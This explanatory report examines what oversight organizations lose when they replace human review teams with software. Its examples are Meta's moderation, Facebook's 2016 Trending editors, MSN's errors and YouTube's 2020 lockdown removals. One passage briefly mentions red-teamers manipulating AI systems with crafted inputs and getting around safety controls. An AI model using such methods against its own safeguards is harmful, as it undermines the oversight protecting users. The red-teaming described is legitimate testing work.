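# What oversight capacity organizations lose when they cut human review teams

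## What human review teams do and how they have been cut

An organization pays a human review team to judge individual outputs, posts or products against a standard and to correct or stop the ones that fail. Such teams include editors who choose and check stories for a news portal, content moderators on social networks, staff who assess new app features for risks, and people who score and test AI laboratories' models. Most of what the public knows about these teams comes from online platforms, where trust and safety departments write, enforce and measure the rules on harmful content and conduct. Contractors' staff do some of the reviewing, an arrangement known as outsourced moderation. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has put the number of people reviewing posts for it at over 15,000.

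Since 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter, TikTok and others have cut human review teams, often replacing them with software. What an organization loses depends on what the reviewers did, and the simplest way to find that out is to follow one post.

### One post's way through review

When someone publishes a post on Facebook, a program called a classifier scores how likely the post is to break a rule, often before any other user has seen it. Based on that score, a separate enforcement system deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a human review team (Meta, 2022). Which of these happens depends on the threshold, the score above which the system removes a post or sends it to a person.

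Suppose a classifier scores posts from 0 to 1, and a platform deletes everything above 0.95 and has people review everything between 0.6 and 0.95. If the platform lowers the upper threshold to 0.8, it automatically deletes more violations but also more posts that break no rule, which is over-enforcement. If it raises the lower threshold to 0.8 instead, people review fewer posts and more violations stay up, which is under-enforcement. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) reserves automatic removal for cases where a violation is extremely likely, so people handle the doubtful ones. A company that cuts its reviewers has to let the queue of doubtful cases grow, leave those posts up, or delete on weaker evidence, unless it finds a better classifier that leaves fewer posts in doubt.

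Posts that users report may join the same queue. Meta ranks posts in the queue by how severe the harm could be, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break its rules. Software routes each post to reviewers who know the language and the subject, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. Before Meta ranked posts this way, reviewers spent the vast majority of their time on user reports, many of them about minor or harmless posts.

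A person then decides, sometimes at a glance, as with a nude photograph that the classifier missed. Other decisions depend on who is speaking and to whom. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of a word that one person uses as a racial slur and another uses as a form of self-empowerment. Meta's reviewers have a tool that highlights slurs by region, but they still make the decision themselves. A reviewer who cannot settle a case can pass it to subject specialists or policy staff. A user whose post is deleted can appeal, and the platform's reinstatement rate is the share of appealed removals that it reverses.

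Meta also keeps the decision as data. The reviewer marks which rule the post broke, and the company uses these human labels to train its classifiers. People label random samples as well, to measure how the whole system is doing. The main measure is prevalence, the share of all views or items that break a rule. Meta's *Prevalence* defines it by views:

prevalence = estimated views of violating content ÷ estimated total views

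A prevalence of 0.18% to 0.20% for nudity means that 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views were of posts that the rules forbid. The range reflects sampling uncertainty at 95% confidence. Prevalence measures under-enforcement. Meta's *Precision* describes how the company measures over-enforcement, by sampling the posts it has acted on and estimating how many broke a rule. At a precision of 98% to 99%, between 100 and 200 of every 10,000 removals are mistakes. The people who label these samples also make mistakes, so Meta may have two of them judge the same item and a third decide if they disagree.

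### What the people contribute

Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) lists four ways users see harmful posts. The platform finds the post too late, takes too long to review it, misjudges it, or never finds it. These failures and the later stages of the path suggest six things that reviewers do.

Human reviewers judge context and catch errors made by automated systems. Meta gives the example of a misleading image about public health. One person takes a screenshot of it, and another changes two words so that the headline becomes true. People easily see the difference, but a classifier may delete the corrected version along with the original, or miss the screenshot because a menu bar has changed the picture.

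Reviewers act on posts promptly, which matters because a post gathers views while it waits. They also cover different languages, and a platform with no reviewer who reads a given language depends on its software alone for posts in that language. Reviewers also supply the labels used to train moderation software, and newer software still depends on them. The large language models that Meta now uses for moderation learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. At AI laboratories, the corresponding job belongs to human raters, who compare or score AI outputs for training or evaluation.

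The last function is objecting before a release. In content moderation this happens only to a small extent, when a reviewer escalates an unusual case and policy staff have to reconsider the rule. In product development it is a separate job. Meta's own employees used to assess the risks of updates to its apps, including risks to young users and the spread of falsehoods, and they needed sign-off from others before an update could go out, according to Fortune (2025). AI laboratories use red-teamers, people who try to make a system fail or do harm before others can. Their methods include manipulating the system with crafted inputs and getting around its safety controls, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Cyber Glossary*. Tech Coalition, an industry group concerned with child safety, advises bringing subject experts into this work and warns that a fixed set of test prompts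 may miss new threats. Moderators and red-teamers can work for the same contractor. Workers at Covalen, a Dublin firm that supplies Meta, described writing prompts meant to trick an AI system into producing harmful or illegal content, according to AI Directory's summary of a Wired report.

### The case for cutting

The plainest reason for cutting review teams is cost. According to a Financial Times report relayed in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta moved about half of its human review requests to language models in 2025 and wants to pass 90 percent for some types of content by the end of 2026, which should save it billions of dollars a year. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies the 90 percent to staff. But automating 90 percent of decisions may not eliminate 90 percent of jobs, because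 if software takes the easy decisions first, the remaining tenth may take up much more than a tenth of the reviewers' time.

Meta disputes that cost is the motive and cites quality instead. It says that in its tests since March 2026, language models have made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. In 2025 the company had already written that such models were outperforming people in select policy areas, as quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*. Meta (2026), announcing the wider rollout, added that the new systems respond faster to events and work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, compared with its earlier coverage of about 80 languages. It also argued that models are more consistent. Two moderators can disagree about the same post, which is why Meta needs tie-breakers for its samples, while one model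 can apply the same reading of a rule to billions of posts. But if that reading is wrong, the model will repeat the mistake across those posts.

Moderation also harms the people who do it, because it exposes them to violence and abuse every day. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the writer Charles Arthur, who says that people who moderate the worst material suffer trauma, while software that spares them takes away jobs and accountability. Pay and conditions add to the problem. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, notes that critics have called Sama, for years Meta's moderation contractor in Africa, a "sweatshop". Meta lists the repetitive review of graphic content among the tasks better suited to technology.

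This is a good argument for automating the review of graphic material, especially copies of images that software already recognizes. It is a weaker argument for cutting whole teams, since much of what moderators see is not graphic. Automation can also make the job worse for the remaining reviewers, who spend more of each day on the worst posts when software clears the harmless ones and ranks the rest by severity.

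### Four kinds of cut

Some companies have replaced human reviewers with software. Facebook did this in August 2016 with Trending, its list of topics in the news. Meta's *Search FYI* said automation would let the feature cover more topics for more people, and acknowledged that feedback earlier that year, when the team faced allegations of political bias, had brought the change forward. Quartz's *Facebook is trying to get rid of bias in Trending news* reported that the company laid off 15 to 18 contracted editors; a later count, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Facebook Trending Stories Are Now Guided Programmatically, Obviously*, is 26. Meta also replaced human reviewers with software in its product risk reviews in 2025, according to an NPR story carried by WYSU (2025). Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reports the same change in TikTok's moderation.

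The usual example of layoffs without replacement is Twitter, now X. The company dismantled large parts of its trust and safety department after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, according to *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a commentary from APC, a network of digital rights groups.

An organization can also cut reviewers by ending a vendor contract. The vendor employs these reviewers, and what they know about the task leaves with them. In 2020 Microsoft ended its contract with the British news agency PA Media, whose journalists chose stories and wrote headlines for the Microsoft News site (Tobitt, 2020, *27 jobs lost at PA as Microsoft cancels contract to use AI*). It also let the contracts of about 50 news producers at MSN lapse while keeping its own full-time producers, who did similar work, according to The Chronicle. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely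 less on outside moderation firms such as Accenture (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*). Covalen's staff in Dublin then faced their second round of cuts in six months (Outsource Accelerator, *Covalen layoffs hit hundreds as Meta shifts to AI moderation*).

Temporary absence differs from the other cuts because reviewers keep their jobs and skills. It happened in 2020, when distancing rules sent moderators home and platforms gave most of their work to algorithms. Marc Faddoul called this a "forced experiment" in Brookings' *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation*. When reviewers return, they may not get back all the work that was automated. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) revisits the automation that platforms adopted in the first weeks of the pandemic and concludes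 that it will remain.

Real cases mix these kinds. Microsoft, for one, both ended contracts and automated the work.

| Organization | Year | Staff cut | Reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (Trending) | 2016 | 15–18 contracted editors, or 26 | Cover more topics for more people; user feedback | Meta; Quartz; Pixel Envy |
| Microsoft News, UK | 2020 | 27 PA Media journalists | Regular evaluation of the business | Tobitt |
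| Microsoft (MSN) | 2020 | About 50 contracted news producers | Regular evaluation of the business | The Chronicle |
| Major social media platforms | 2020 | Much of the moderation workforce, temporarily | Social distancing | Brookings |
| Twitter (now X) | 2022 | Large parts of trust and safety | — (cuts followed a change of owner) | APC |
| Meta (product risk) | 2025 | Human risk assessors | Moving faster against competitors | WYSU |
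| Meta (vendors) | 2026 | Contractors' moderators | More accurate AI systems | Meta |
| Covalen, Dublin | 2026 | Up to 720 workers | "Reduced demand and operational requirements" | Outsource Accelerator; AI Directory |
| Meta (own staff) | 2026 | 8,000 employees, some from integrity teams | Investment in AI | APC |
| TikTok | 2026 | Human moderators | AI-first moderation | Elton |

### Why the effects are hard to isolate

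The effect of a cut is clearest when the same measure is taken before and after it, and the rules, owner and software stay the same. Hardly any of these cases comes close to meeting those conditions. Twitter's new owner reinstated suspended accounts and began selling verification while the trust and safety staff were leaving, so a later rise in abuse could come from the missing staff, the returning users or both. Meta was loosening its rules on speech when its risk reviewers lost their role. Even the 2020 lockdown, which reduced staff for an outside reason, coincided with record traffic and many claims about a new disease.

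Published measures can also change when no reviewers have left. In the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% after changes to the rules, TechRound reported, and violent material rose to about 0.09%, partly because Meta had adjusted its filters to make fewer wrongful removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows the prevalence of nudity on Instagram rising from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed this apparent increase to better training for reviewers, which affected how they labeled the samples. Cutting a review team could also distort the figure by changing who labels the samples. Meta has since moved from quarterly to half-yearly reports and will use AI tools to help measure prevalence in the next ones, so comparisons across 2026 will involve figures measured in different ways.

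Software can find nearly all the hate speech a platform removes even when the platform removes little of the hate speech posted. According to Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), software found over 97% of the hate speech that the company removed, up from 23.6% when it began reporting. Yet internal documents from the same period, described in Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*, put the share of all hate speech that Facebook acted on at three to five percent. If users post 1,000 hateful items and the platform removes 40, of which software found 39, the first figure is 97.5% and the second is 4%. Meta acknowledges that the first figure leaves out whatever its systems miss, and prefers prevalence for that reason.

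Often there is no public figure. Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan, in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology*, explain that platforms long kept their enforcement confidential, partly to protect staff from threats and partly to avoid teaching abusers how to evade it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), which describes a measurement system at Pinterest, reports mostly relative changes in prevalence because the absolute levels for sensitive policies are still confidential. It also found that prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, so outsiders cannot reliably estimate it by counting complaints.

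The remaining evidence is testimony from people with a stake in the answer. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that layoffs had shrunk some moderation teams by half or two-thirds. They also said the software was removing legitimate posts, especially outside English. Meta responded with its 13 percent and 10 percent figures. The two accounts can both be true because Meta's figures are averages, which can improve while results in a less common language get worse.

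## Unwritten know-how: the trending-news editors at Facebook and Microsoft

A company that replaces its reviewers has to pass on what they knew, and some of that may exist only in their heads. Tacit knowledge is skill that people use in their work but have not written down, and often cannot. The idea comes from the Hungarian-British chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out one face among thousands without being able to explain how.

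The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing in physics. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. Its inventors had published the design, but no laboratory working from written sources alone built one that worked. Those that succeeded had all been in touch with people who already had a working laser, and some failed even with that help. Collins later traced one difficulty to a wire that had to be short. Some scientists with working lasers did not know that the length mattered, so they could not have included it in the instructions.

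Collins went on to distinguish knowledge that people have not written down from knowledge that others can learn only by spending time with those who have it, such as fluency in a language. Interviewing reviewers before they leave lets a company collect their unwritten rules, but not their trained sense that something sounds wrong.

In news selection, this sense helps an editor recognize satire and hoaxes, know which outlets check their facts, and distinguish events with similar names. It also helps an editor notice when confirmation is missing. For example, if a television network really had fired its best-known presenter, every large news organization would have the story within the hour.

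### How Facebook's editors worked

Facebook launched Trending in January 2014 and had the contractor Accenture hire a review team for it that July, according to Facebook's letter to Senator John Thune, chairman of the US Senate's commerce committee (Facebook, 2016). Software looked for sudden rises in posts on a subject, scanned headlines from news sites, and queued possible topics. An editor then checked that each topic matched a real event, wrote a short description and gave it a category. *Information About Trending Topics* (Osofsky, 2016) gives the example of #lunch, which isn't news even though people everywhere post about it at midday.

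Osofsky, a Facebook vice president, said that editors rejected about 40% of the topics in the queue, and the letter to Thune put the share as high as half. Two-thirds of the topics that editors set aside had no real event behind them. Duplicates and thinly sourced topics were the next most common, and hoaxes were rare. Editors put a timer on each topic they set aside, usually for about a day, and looked again if people were still posting about it.

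Editors also corrected topic names. When an airline towelette that turned up in Australia revived interest in the missing Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, the software labeled the topic "Western Australia", and editors changed it to the name of the flight. During the 2015 attacks in Paris, they replaced "Vincennes", a place, with "Charlie Hebdo", the newspaper that terrorists had attacked. Facebook improved the software while the editors were still there, and by 2016 they rarely needed the correction tool.

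Facebook had written down much of the job. Editors had to base a description on reports from at least three of about a thousand listed outlets. To judge a story's importance, they counted how many of ten major news organizations were leading with it. The Guardian published a leaked 21-page guide on May 12, 2016, according to Quartz's *Leaked documents show Facebook's trending stories are often hand-picked by humans*. Extracts in The Awl's *If You Trend It, They Will Click* include an instruction to assume that each waiting topic was a real event "until proven otherwise", so the default was to accept topics even when editors reviewed them.

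A second internal guide, Facebook's *In the Story*, covered the choice of posts for topic pages, but its written rules didn't settle every case. Whoever wrote a post had to have a direct part in the story. Editors had to support this with a reference to Wikipedia or an approved publisher, and the software would not save an entry without one. But Facebook explained what "a direct part" meant mostly through pairs of cases. For example, Rolling Stone magazine qualified when it retracted a story about rapes at a university, but not when it published the story. Editors took doubtful cases to a shift lead or a copy editor. When a company teaches a rule by examples and tells people to ask a senior colleague about the rest, it probably can't state the rule in full. New editors also shadowed experienced ones after their formal training, which is roughly how the laser builders learned.

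By one former editor's account, Facebook made little effort to collect what its editors learned on the job. In Digiday's *Confessions of an ex-Facebook trending news curator*, the editor said that the software's preset keywords were sometimes wrong, that editors had nowhere to report the errors, and that quotas discouraged them from asking each other questions.

### The bias allegations

On May 9, 2016, the technology site Gizmodo quoted a former worker who said that Facebook's trending-news team "routinely suppressed" stories of interest to conservatives, as Reuters reported in Fortune's *Facebook 'Trending' Topics Bias Report Sparks Social Media Fury* (2016). The main argument against relying on editors' judgment is that it may reflect their politics.

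Facebook investigated and told Thune that it had found no systematic bias. It checked over 600 decisions on the subjects named in the press, such as Ted Cruz, whom editors had accepted as a topic more than 160 times. It also analyzed over 3,000 decisions from the previous 90 days and found that editors approved liberal and conservative topics at virtually identical rates. It labeled topics as liberal or conservative using the political affiliations that people posting about them had declared on their profiles.

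Equal approval rates don't show that the editors held conservative topics to the same standard as liberal ones. Equal rates could result from harsher treatment if the conservative topics in the queue were better sourced, or from leniency if they were worse sourced. The editor who spoke to Digiday denied that bias was systemic but said that 90% of the team was liberal and that a story from a site like Breitbart needed more outside confirmation than one from a liberal site. Facebook conceded that a rule it used until July 2015 may have delayed topics that the major news organizations were not covering.

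The critics had a point, because an editor's sense of which outlets are reliable can turn into distrust of outlets whose politics the editor dislikes, without the editor noticing. Tacit judgment is hard to audit for the same reason it is hard to write down. But the Digiday editor also said that after Gizmodo's report Facebook added checks, liberal outlets got more scrutiny, and the unequal treatment more or less stopped. By this account, supervision had largely fixed the problem before Facebook dismissed anyone.

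Facebook also announced policy changes three months before it cut the team. In the letter of May 23, it said it would stop using the list of a thousand outlets, the list of ten and the feed of news headlines. It also said it would delete the guideline that let editors set a topic aside if its source seemed unreliable, because the guideline gave them more discretion than Facebook had intended.

### The dismissal and the Megyn Kelly story

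Quartz reported that Facebook told the editors at 4 p.m. on Friday, August 26, 2016, that they had lost their jobs and asked them to leave the building by 5. Reports differ on how many were dismissed. The Atlantic, as quoted in Pixel Envy, counted 19 curators and seven copy editors, and Lichterman (2016) gave the same total of 26 for Nieman Lab. The other count, up to 18, may leave out the copy editors, though none of these reports says so. All of the dismissed editors had been at Facebook for less than 18 months, so they must have brought much of their skill from journalism.

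Engineers took over the reviewing. Facebook (now Meta) said that people would still confirm that topics matched real events, but the engineers followed a lower standard than the editors, who had to verify topics independently. The Washington Post described the new rules in an article that the Daily Herald reprinted as *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors*. Engineers had to accept a topic if it had three recent articles from any source, or one recent article and five related posts. They did not vet the linked articles.

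Facebook removed another safeguard, perhaps without meaning to, when it stopped having editors write topic descriptions. To write one, an editor had to read about the story and find sources for it. Software then took over, picking an article and displaying an extract, so a topic could appear without anyone having read the article under it.

That weekend the name of Megyn Kelly, then a Fox News presenter, appeared in Trending above a headline that called her a traitor and said Fox had thrown her out for backing Hillary Clinton. Fox had not fired her, and she had not endorsed Clinton. A Post article, which Gadgets 360 reprinted as *Three Days After Removing Human Editors, Facebook Is Already Trending Fake News*, traced the story's origin. The site Ending the Fed had copied it from a second site, which had taken it from a third, and all three used the same "BREAKING" headline. The third site's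 only news source was a Vanity Fair article about Fox's efforts to keep Kelly.

A rule that counts articles from any source would count those three copies as three confirmations. BuzzFeed News pointed out that fake-news and highly partisan sites constantly republish each other's stories, so counting sources would keep failing in this way.

Reports differ on how long the story stayed up. The Post estimated several hours, based on comments on Twitter, and said Kelly's name disappeared at about 9:30 a.m. Eastern on Monday. The Atlantic reported that the topic trended from Sunday evening to early Monday, while BuzzFeed News said it trended for nearly 24 hours. Facebook showed different users different lists, which may explain some of the disagreement.

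Osofsky apologized in a statement that Netimperative reproduced. He said the topic had enough articles and posts about it, and "the Trending review team accepted it thinking it was a real-world topic". The team later looked at it again and recognized that it was a hoax.

So a person had approved the story. Facebook still had human reviewers at that point in the process, but it had lost the ones with editorial training and dropped the rules that told reviewers to look for confirmation. For this story, at least, the change of rules probably mattered more. A trained editor might also have had to accept the topic under the new rules. Searching the listed outlets for confirmation takes patience more than skill, so an engineer following the old rules would have done it and found none.

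### What trended afterwards

The Post then checked whether the Kelly story was an isolated case. Its reporters logged every story that trended on four accounts, checking hourly during workdays from August 31 to September 22, 2016 (Ingram, 2016, *Facebook Still Has a Fake News Problem*). They found five stories that were "indisputably fake" and three that were "profoundly inaccurate". One credited the new iPhone with magical powers and came from a site with "fakingnews" in its address. Another came from SportsPickle, a well-known satirical site, and a tabloid article claimed that the September 11 attacks were a controlled demolition.

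Eight bad stories in 17 weekdays is about one every two weekdays. The true number was probably higher, because the Post watched only four personalized lists, and only during working hours. The Post did not say how many stories it logged in total, so nobody can calculate an error rate. It also had no comparable log from before the dismissal, so the count shows that false stories kept getting through, but not how many more got through than before.

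There is some indirect evidence about the earlier period. Facebook's Signal tool listed topics before and after approval. The Post described the unapproved list as an unreadable mass of place names, sports teams and conspiracies, so the reviewers must have been removing a lot. BuzzFeed News judged that the editors had been fairly effective at keeping fake stories out, but gave no figures.

Other faults were less serious. Gizmodo's *Facebook's Trending News Is A Total Mess* found Beyoncé listed under politics for a performance at a music awards show. Facebook's corrections also became somewhat less precise. The editors had been able to reject an article the software chose and still keep the topic. When the September 11 article appeared, Facebook temporarily removed the whole topic, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook's news algorithm promotes 9/11 'truther' article*.

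The editors had never checked ordinary posts, so cutting them does not explain Facebook's wider trouble with false news in 2016. Poynter (2016) found at least five Facebook pages that shared the Kelly story after the company had called it a hoax, and one of those posts drew 17,000 reactions.

Facebook relied on better software. In 2017 it started showing everyone in a region the same topics, as it explained in *Continuing Our Updates to Trending* (2017). It chose the stories for each topic by how much people engaged with the article and its publisher, and by whether other articles linked to it. Facebook said in *Update on Trending* (2017) that there was no fixed list of eligible publishers. These signals measure more than the number of articles, but partisan sites that draw large audiences and link to each other can still score well on all of them.

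Facebook closed Trending in June 2018. In *Removing Trending From Facebook*, Hardiman (2018) said that people had found it less and less useful, that it was available in only five countries, and that it accounted for less than 1.5% of news publishers' clicks on average. The Digiday editor had predicted that falling quality would lead to the closure. Hardiman did not cite this as a reason, and pointed to a shift toward phones and video. The closure ended any chance of finding out whether the software would have caught up with the editors.

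### Microsoft's news pages

Microsoft cut its news editors in 2020, with no bias scandal to answer. The British team, from the contractor PA Media, had maintained the news pages of the MSN website and the Edge browser, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft sacks journalists to replace them with robots*. The American news producers' contracts ended on June 30, ITPro's *Microsoft to replace journalists with AI* reported. One of the British journalists told Press Gazette that Microsoft wanted the new system in place for its financial year, which began on July 1. That left about a month for any handover. PA could not move most of the journalists to other work because of the pandemic, so it largely lost their experience too.

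The first widely reported error came before the handover was complete. In June 2020 the Guardian reported that MSN had illustrated an article about the singer Jade Thirlwall's experiences of racism with a photograph of Leigh-Anne Pinnock, another member of the band Little Mix. Microsoft blamed a feature it was testing, which had picked a different image from the original page.

Several more errors drew attention in 2023. In August, Microsoft's travel pages recommended the Ottawa Food Bank, a charity for people who cannot afford groceries, as a tourist attraction and suggested going on an empty stomach. In September, MSN carried an obituary whose headline called the basketball player Brandon Hunter "useless". That autumn, the Guardian complained that Microsoft had placed an automated poll beside a Guardian report of a young woman's death, asking readers to guess whether the cause was murder,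 accident or suicide. In a November report, CNN connected such errors to the 2020 cuts.

That connection is loose, because three years had passed and Microsoft had added new features, such as the poll, that the old editors never had to check. These are also only the errors that outsiders noticed among a very large number of stories, and there is no count from before 2020 for comparison. The food bank article is still useful evidence, because Microsoft blamed human error and said that a person had reviewed the article. As with the Kelly story, having a human reviewer did not mean that anyone had read the text as an editor would.

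### Reddit's volunteer moderators

Volunteers, not paid staff, run Reddit's communities, but they can still have expertise that a replacement lacks. In June 2023 many of them closed their communities to protest new charges for outside apps that used Reddit's data. Reddit replaced some of those who refused to reopen.

One of the affected communities was about home canning, where mistakes can be fatal. The spores that cause botulism survive boiling water and can grow in a sealed jar of low-acid food, such as beans or meat. That September, Ars Technica reported that former moderators feared their replacements might not know enough to catch unsafe advice. This was a prediction from people Reddit had just removed, and there was no count of dangerous posts before and after their removal.

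Experts have also written down much of what they know about canning. The US Department of Agriculture publishes tested recipes with times and pressures, which a new moderator can look up. The risk is harder to spot in a friendly story about a family recipe when nobody asks whether it is safe. Adding flour to a tested soup recipe slows the heating of the jar, and a moderator who doesn't know that won't think to check.

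### What a checklist or a language model would catch

Many of these errors look obvious enough to catch without expert knowledge. The table sorts the errors by what would probably have stopped them. The answers are estimates, not results from running the original stories through a current model.

| Error | Written checklist | Current language model |
|---|---|---|
| Megyn Kelly's firing | Yes, if it requires a reliable outlet to confirm | Yes, with access to current news |
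| Satire taken as news | Yes for listed sites, no for new ones | Usually, from the text and the site |
| September 11 "demolition" article | Yes, with a list of reliable outlets | Yes |
| Photograph of the wrong singer | Yes, by comparing names with the caption | Yes, if it can see the caption |
| Food bank as a tourist attraction | Unlikely, as few people would think of the rule | Yes |
| Poll beside a report of a death | Yes, once someone has written the rule | Yes, if it sees the whole page |
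| Unsafe change to a canning recipe | Partly, by comparison with tested recipes | Often, if someone asks it to check safety |
| A new false claim that nobody has yet denied | Only by holding the story back | Can flag the thin sourcing but not establish the truth |

On these estimates, a current model would stop most of the errors, including some that a checklist would miss, because it can recognize an absurdity that nobody foresaw. That used to require a person, since the software Facebook used in 2016 only measured how much people were posting. These cases are therefore little evidence of what a company would lose by replacing editors with a good model today.

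The Post's log contains one story of the last type in the table, a thinly sourced report that a Clemson University administrator had kicked a praying man off campus. The university later refuted it. Until somebody contacted the university, there may have been nothing online that contradicted the report. An AI agent could also contact the university, but someone still has to decide whether the story is doubtful enough to hold back, and for how long, when most thinly sourced stories about breaking news turn out to have some basis. Facebook's editors dealt with this by setting a short timer and looking again.

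A checklist that would have stopped the Kelly story also needs a list of trusted outlets, and Facebook had given up its list because of the accusations of bias. Replacing the editors with a language model would not avoid that problem, because the model would have learned in training to treat some outlets as more reliable than others, and it would apply any slant in those judgments to every story. Its owner could at least test for slant by giving the model the same story under the names of a liberal and a conservative site and comparing the answers, which is difficult to do with people.

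## Catching the errors of automated systems: the 2020 lockdown

The coronavirus lockdown of 2020 comes closer to an experiment than the news editors' cases, which had no count of errors from before the cuts. The large platforms were already publishing regular figures on what they removed, and between March and September they worked with far fewer reviewers. They sent the reviewers home for reasons unrelated to the quality of their software. That matters because a company that cuts reviewers only where its software works well should lose less than one that has to cut them everywhere.

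### The choice a platform faces without reviewers

Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 break a rule. A classifier flags 9,000 of the posts that break the rule and 9,900 of the 990,000 harmless ones. It is wrong about only 1% of harmless posts, but harmless posts are so common that they make up over half of what it flags.

Reviewers then look at all 18,900 flagged posts and judge 95% of them correctly. They remove 8,550 bad posts and 495 harmless ones. The 1,450 bad posts still up are the 1,000 that the classifier missed and the 450 that reviewers wrongly cleared.

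Without reviewers, the platform could delete everything the classifier flags. It would catch slightly more bad posts, since nobody would clear any by mistake, but it would delete 20 times as many harmless ones. It could instead raise the classifier's threshold until wrongful removals fell back to 495. The table's figure of 5,000 bad posts caught at that threshold is an assumption. The real number would depend on how well the classifier separates bad posts from harmless ones.

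| Method | Bad posts removed | Bad posts left up | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier and reviewers | 8,550 | 1,450 | 495 |
| Delete everything flagged | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| Raise the threshold | 5,000 | 5,000 | 495 |

Reviewers cleared most of the harmless posts that the classifier flagged, so the platform could set its threshold low enough to flag 90% of violations without deleting thousands of harmless posts. Reviewers add less when the classifier is more accurate. If it flagged the same 9,000 violations but only 500 harmless posts, the platform could delete everything flagged and do about as well as it had with reviewers.

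A platform that loses half its reviewers faces the same choice about the posts its remaining reviewers can't get to. It can also choose differently for different rules, deleting posts on weak evidence where a missed one could do serious harm.

### How the reviewers left

Facebook, Google and Twitter announced their switch to automation at almost the same time in mid-March, according to Politico's *What happened when humans stopped managing social media content*. The article put the number of moderators before the pandemic at more than 30,000. Facebook (2020) said on March 16 that it would send all its contract reviewers home that week and did not expect users to notice much. Three days later it warned that it would make more mistakes, would never review some user reports, and probably wouldn't re-review removed posts when their owners objected.

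Facebook kept paying the contractors in full. Axios' *Facebook will indefinitely pay contractors it has sent home* (2020) reported that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set no end date for the payments and said full-time employees would take over some of the most sensitive work, such as posts about suicide and child exploitation.

The lockdown was a flawed experiment, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how much reviewing stopped. When a reporter asked in August whether human review had fallen by half or to a third, Facebook (2020) had no exact numbers. Guy Rosen, its vice president of integrity, said that most reviewers were back online from home but could not do all of their former work there. Graphic material is hard to review with family members in the room. A fall in removals of such material therefore shows only that the software of the time could not handle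 it without the usual reviewers, not that software could never have done so.

Other things changed in the same weeks. Connecticut Public (2020) reported that platforms were clamping down on false claims about the pandemic, which gave them more posts to review. A French journalist told Rosen that campaign groups in France had seen much more hate speech. Facebook also brought forward a plan to have software rank the whole review queue by severity. The classifiers of 2020 were much worse at reading context than the language models that platforms use now, so the results are better evidence of what reviewers added to that generation of software than of what they would add today.

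### YouTube removes more

In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube said it could have limited enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. Instead, it let software remove more videos without human review, knowing that this would take down some videos that didn't break its rules.

YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June 2020, up from 6.1 million in the previous quarter, according to Tubefilter (2020). This comparison somewhat exaggerates the rise because first-quarter removals were unusually low. WARC, a marketing research company, put them about two million below normal. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives 8,988,500 removals for April to June 2019, which makes the year-on-year rise 27%.

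The increase was much steeper where YouTube had deliberately accepted lower accuracy. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Child safety overtook spam as the most common reason for removal, at 33.5% of the total, MyJoyOnline reported. YouTube acknowledged that the videos removed under the child safety rule included dares and other innocent posts that might endanger minors. A general rise in bad videos during lockdown could explain part of the increase, but it would not obviously be concentrated in the areas where YouTube had chosen to remove videos more broadly.

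YouTube had also said that its reviewers normally prevented wrongful removals by clearing millions of videos that software had flagged each quarter. The reviewers in the example did the same when they cleared 9,405 harmless posts. The number of videos YouTube's reviewers cleared each quarter was of the same order as the 5.3 million increase in removals.

Appeals also point to more mistakes. Uploaders appealed 325,439 removals in the second quarter, up from 165,941 in the first, and the reinstatement rate rose from 25% to 50%. YouTube put back about 161,000 videos, roughly four times as many as before. The higher reinstatement rate is stronger evidence of error than the increase in appeals, because it means that appeals were much more often justified. The increase in appeals is weak evidence by itself because removals also nearly doubled, and uploaders appealed about 2.7% of them in the first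 quarter and 2.9% in the second.

### Why appeals don't give the error rate

The 50% reversal rate applies only to removals that someone appealed, so it doesn't show that half of all YouTube's removals, or 5.7 million videos, were wrong. The 161,000 reinstated videos are 1.4% of all removals. That figure is closer to a minimum for the share of wrongful removals, since many people whose videos YouTube wrongly removed never appealed.

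The true error rate could lie almost anywhere between those figures. If 200 of 1,000 removals are mistakes, and 15 wronged uploaders and 15 who did break a rule appeal, the appeal rate is 3% and the reinstatement rate is 50%. If only 50 of the removals are mistakes but wronged uploaders are more willing to complain, 15 of them might still appeal, along with 15 who broke a rule. The published figures would be identical, although the error rate would be 5% instead of 20%.

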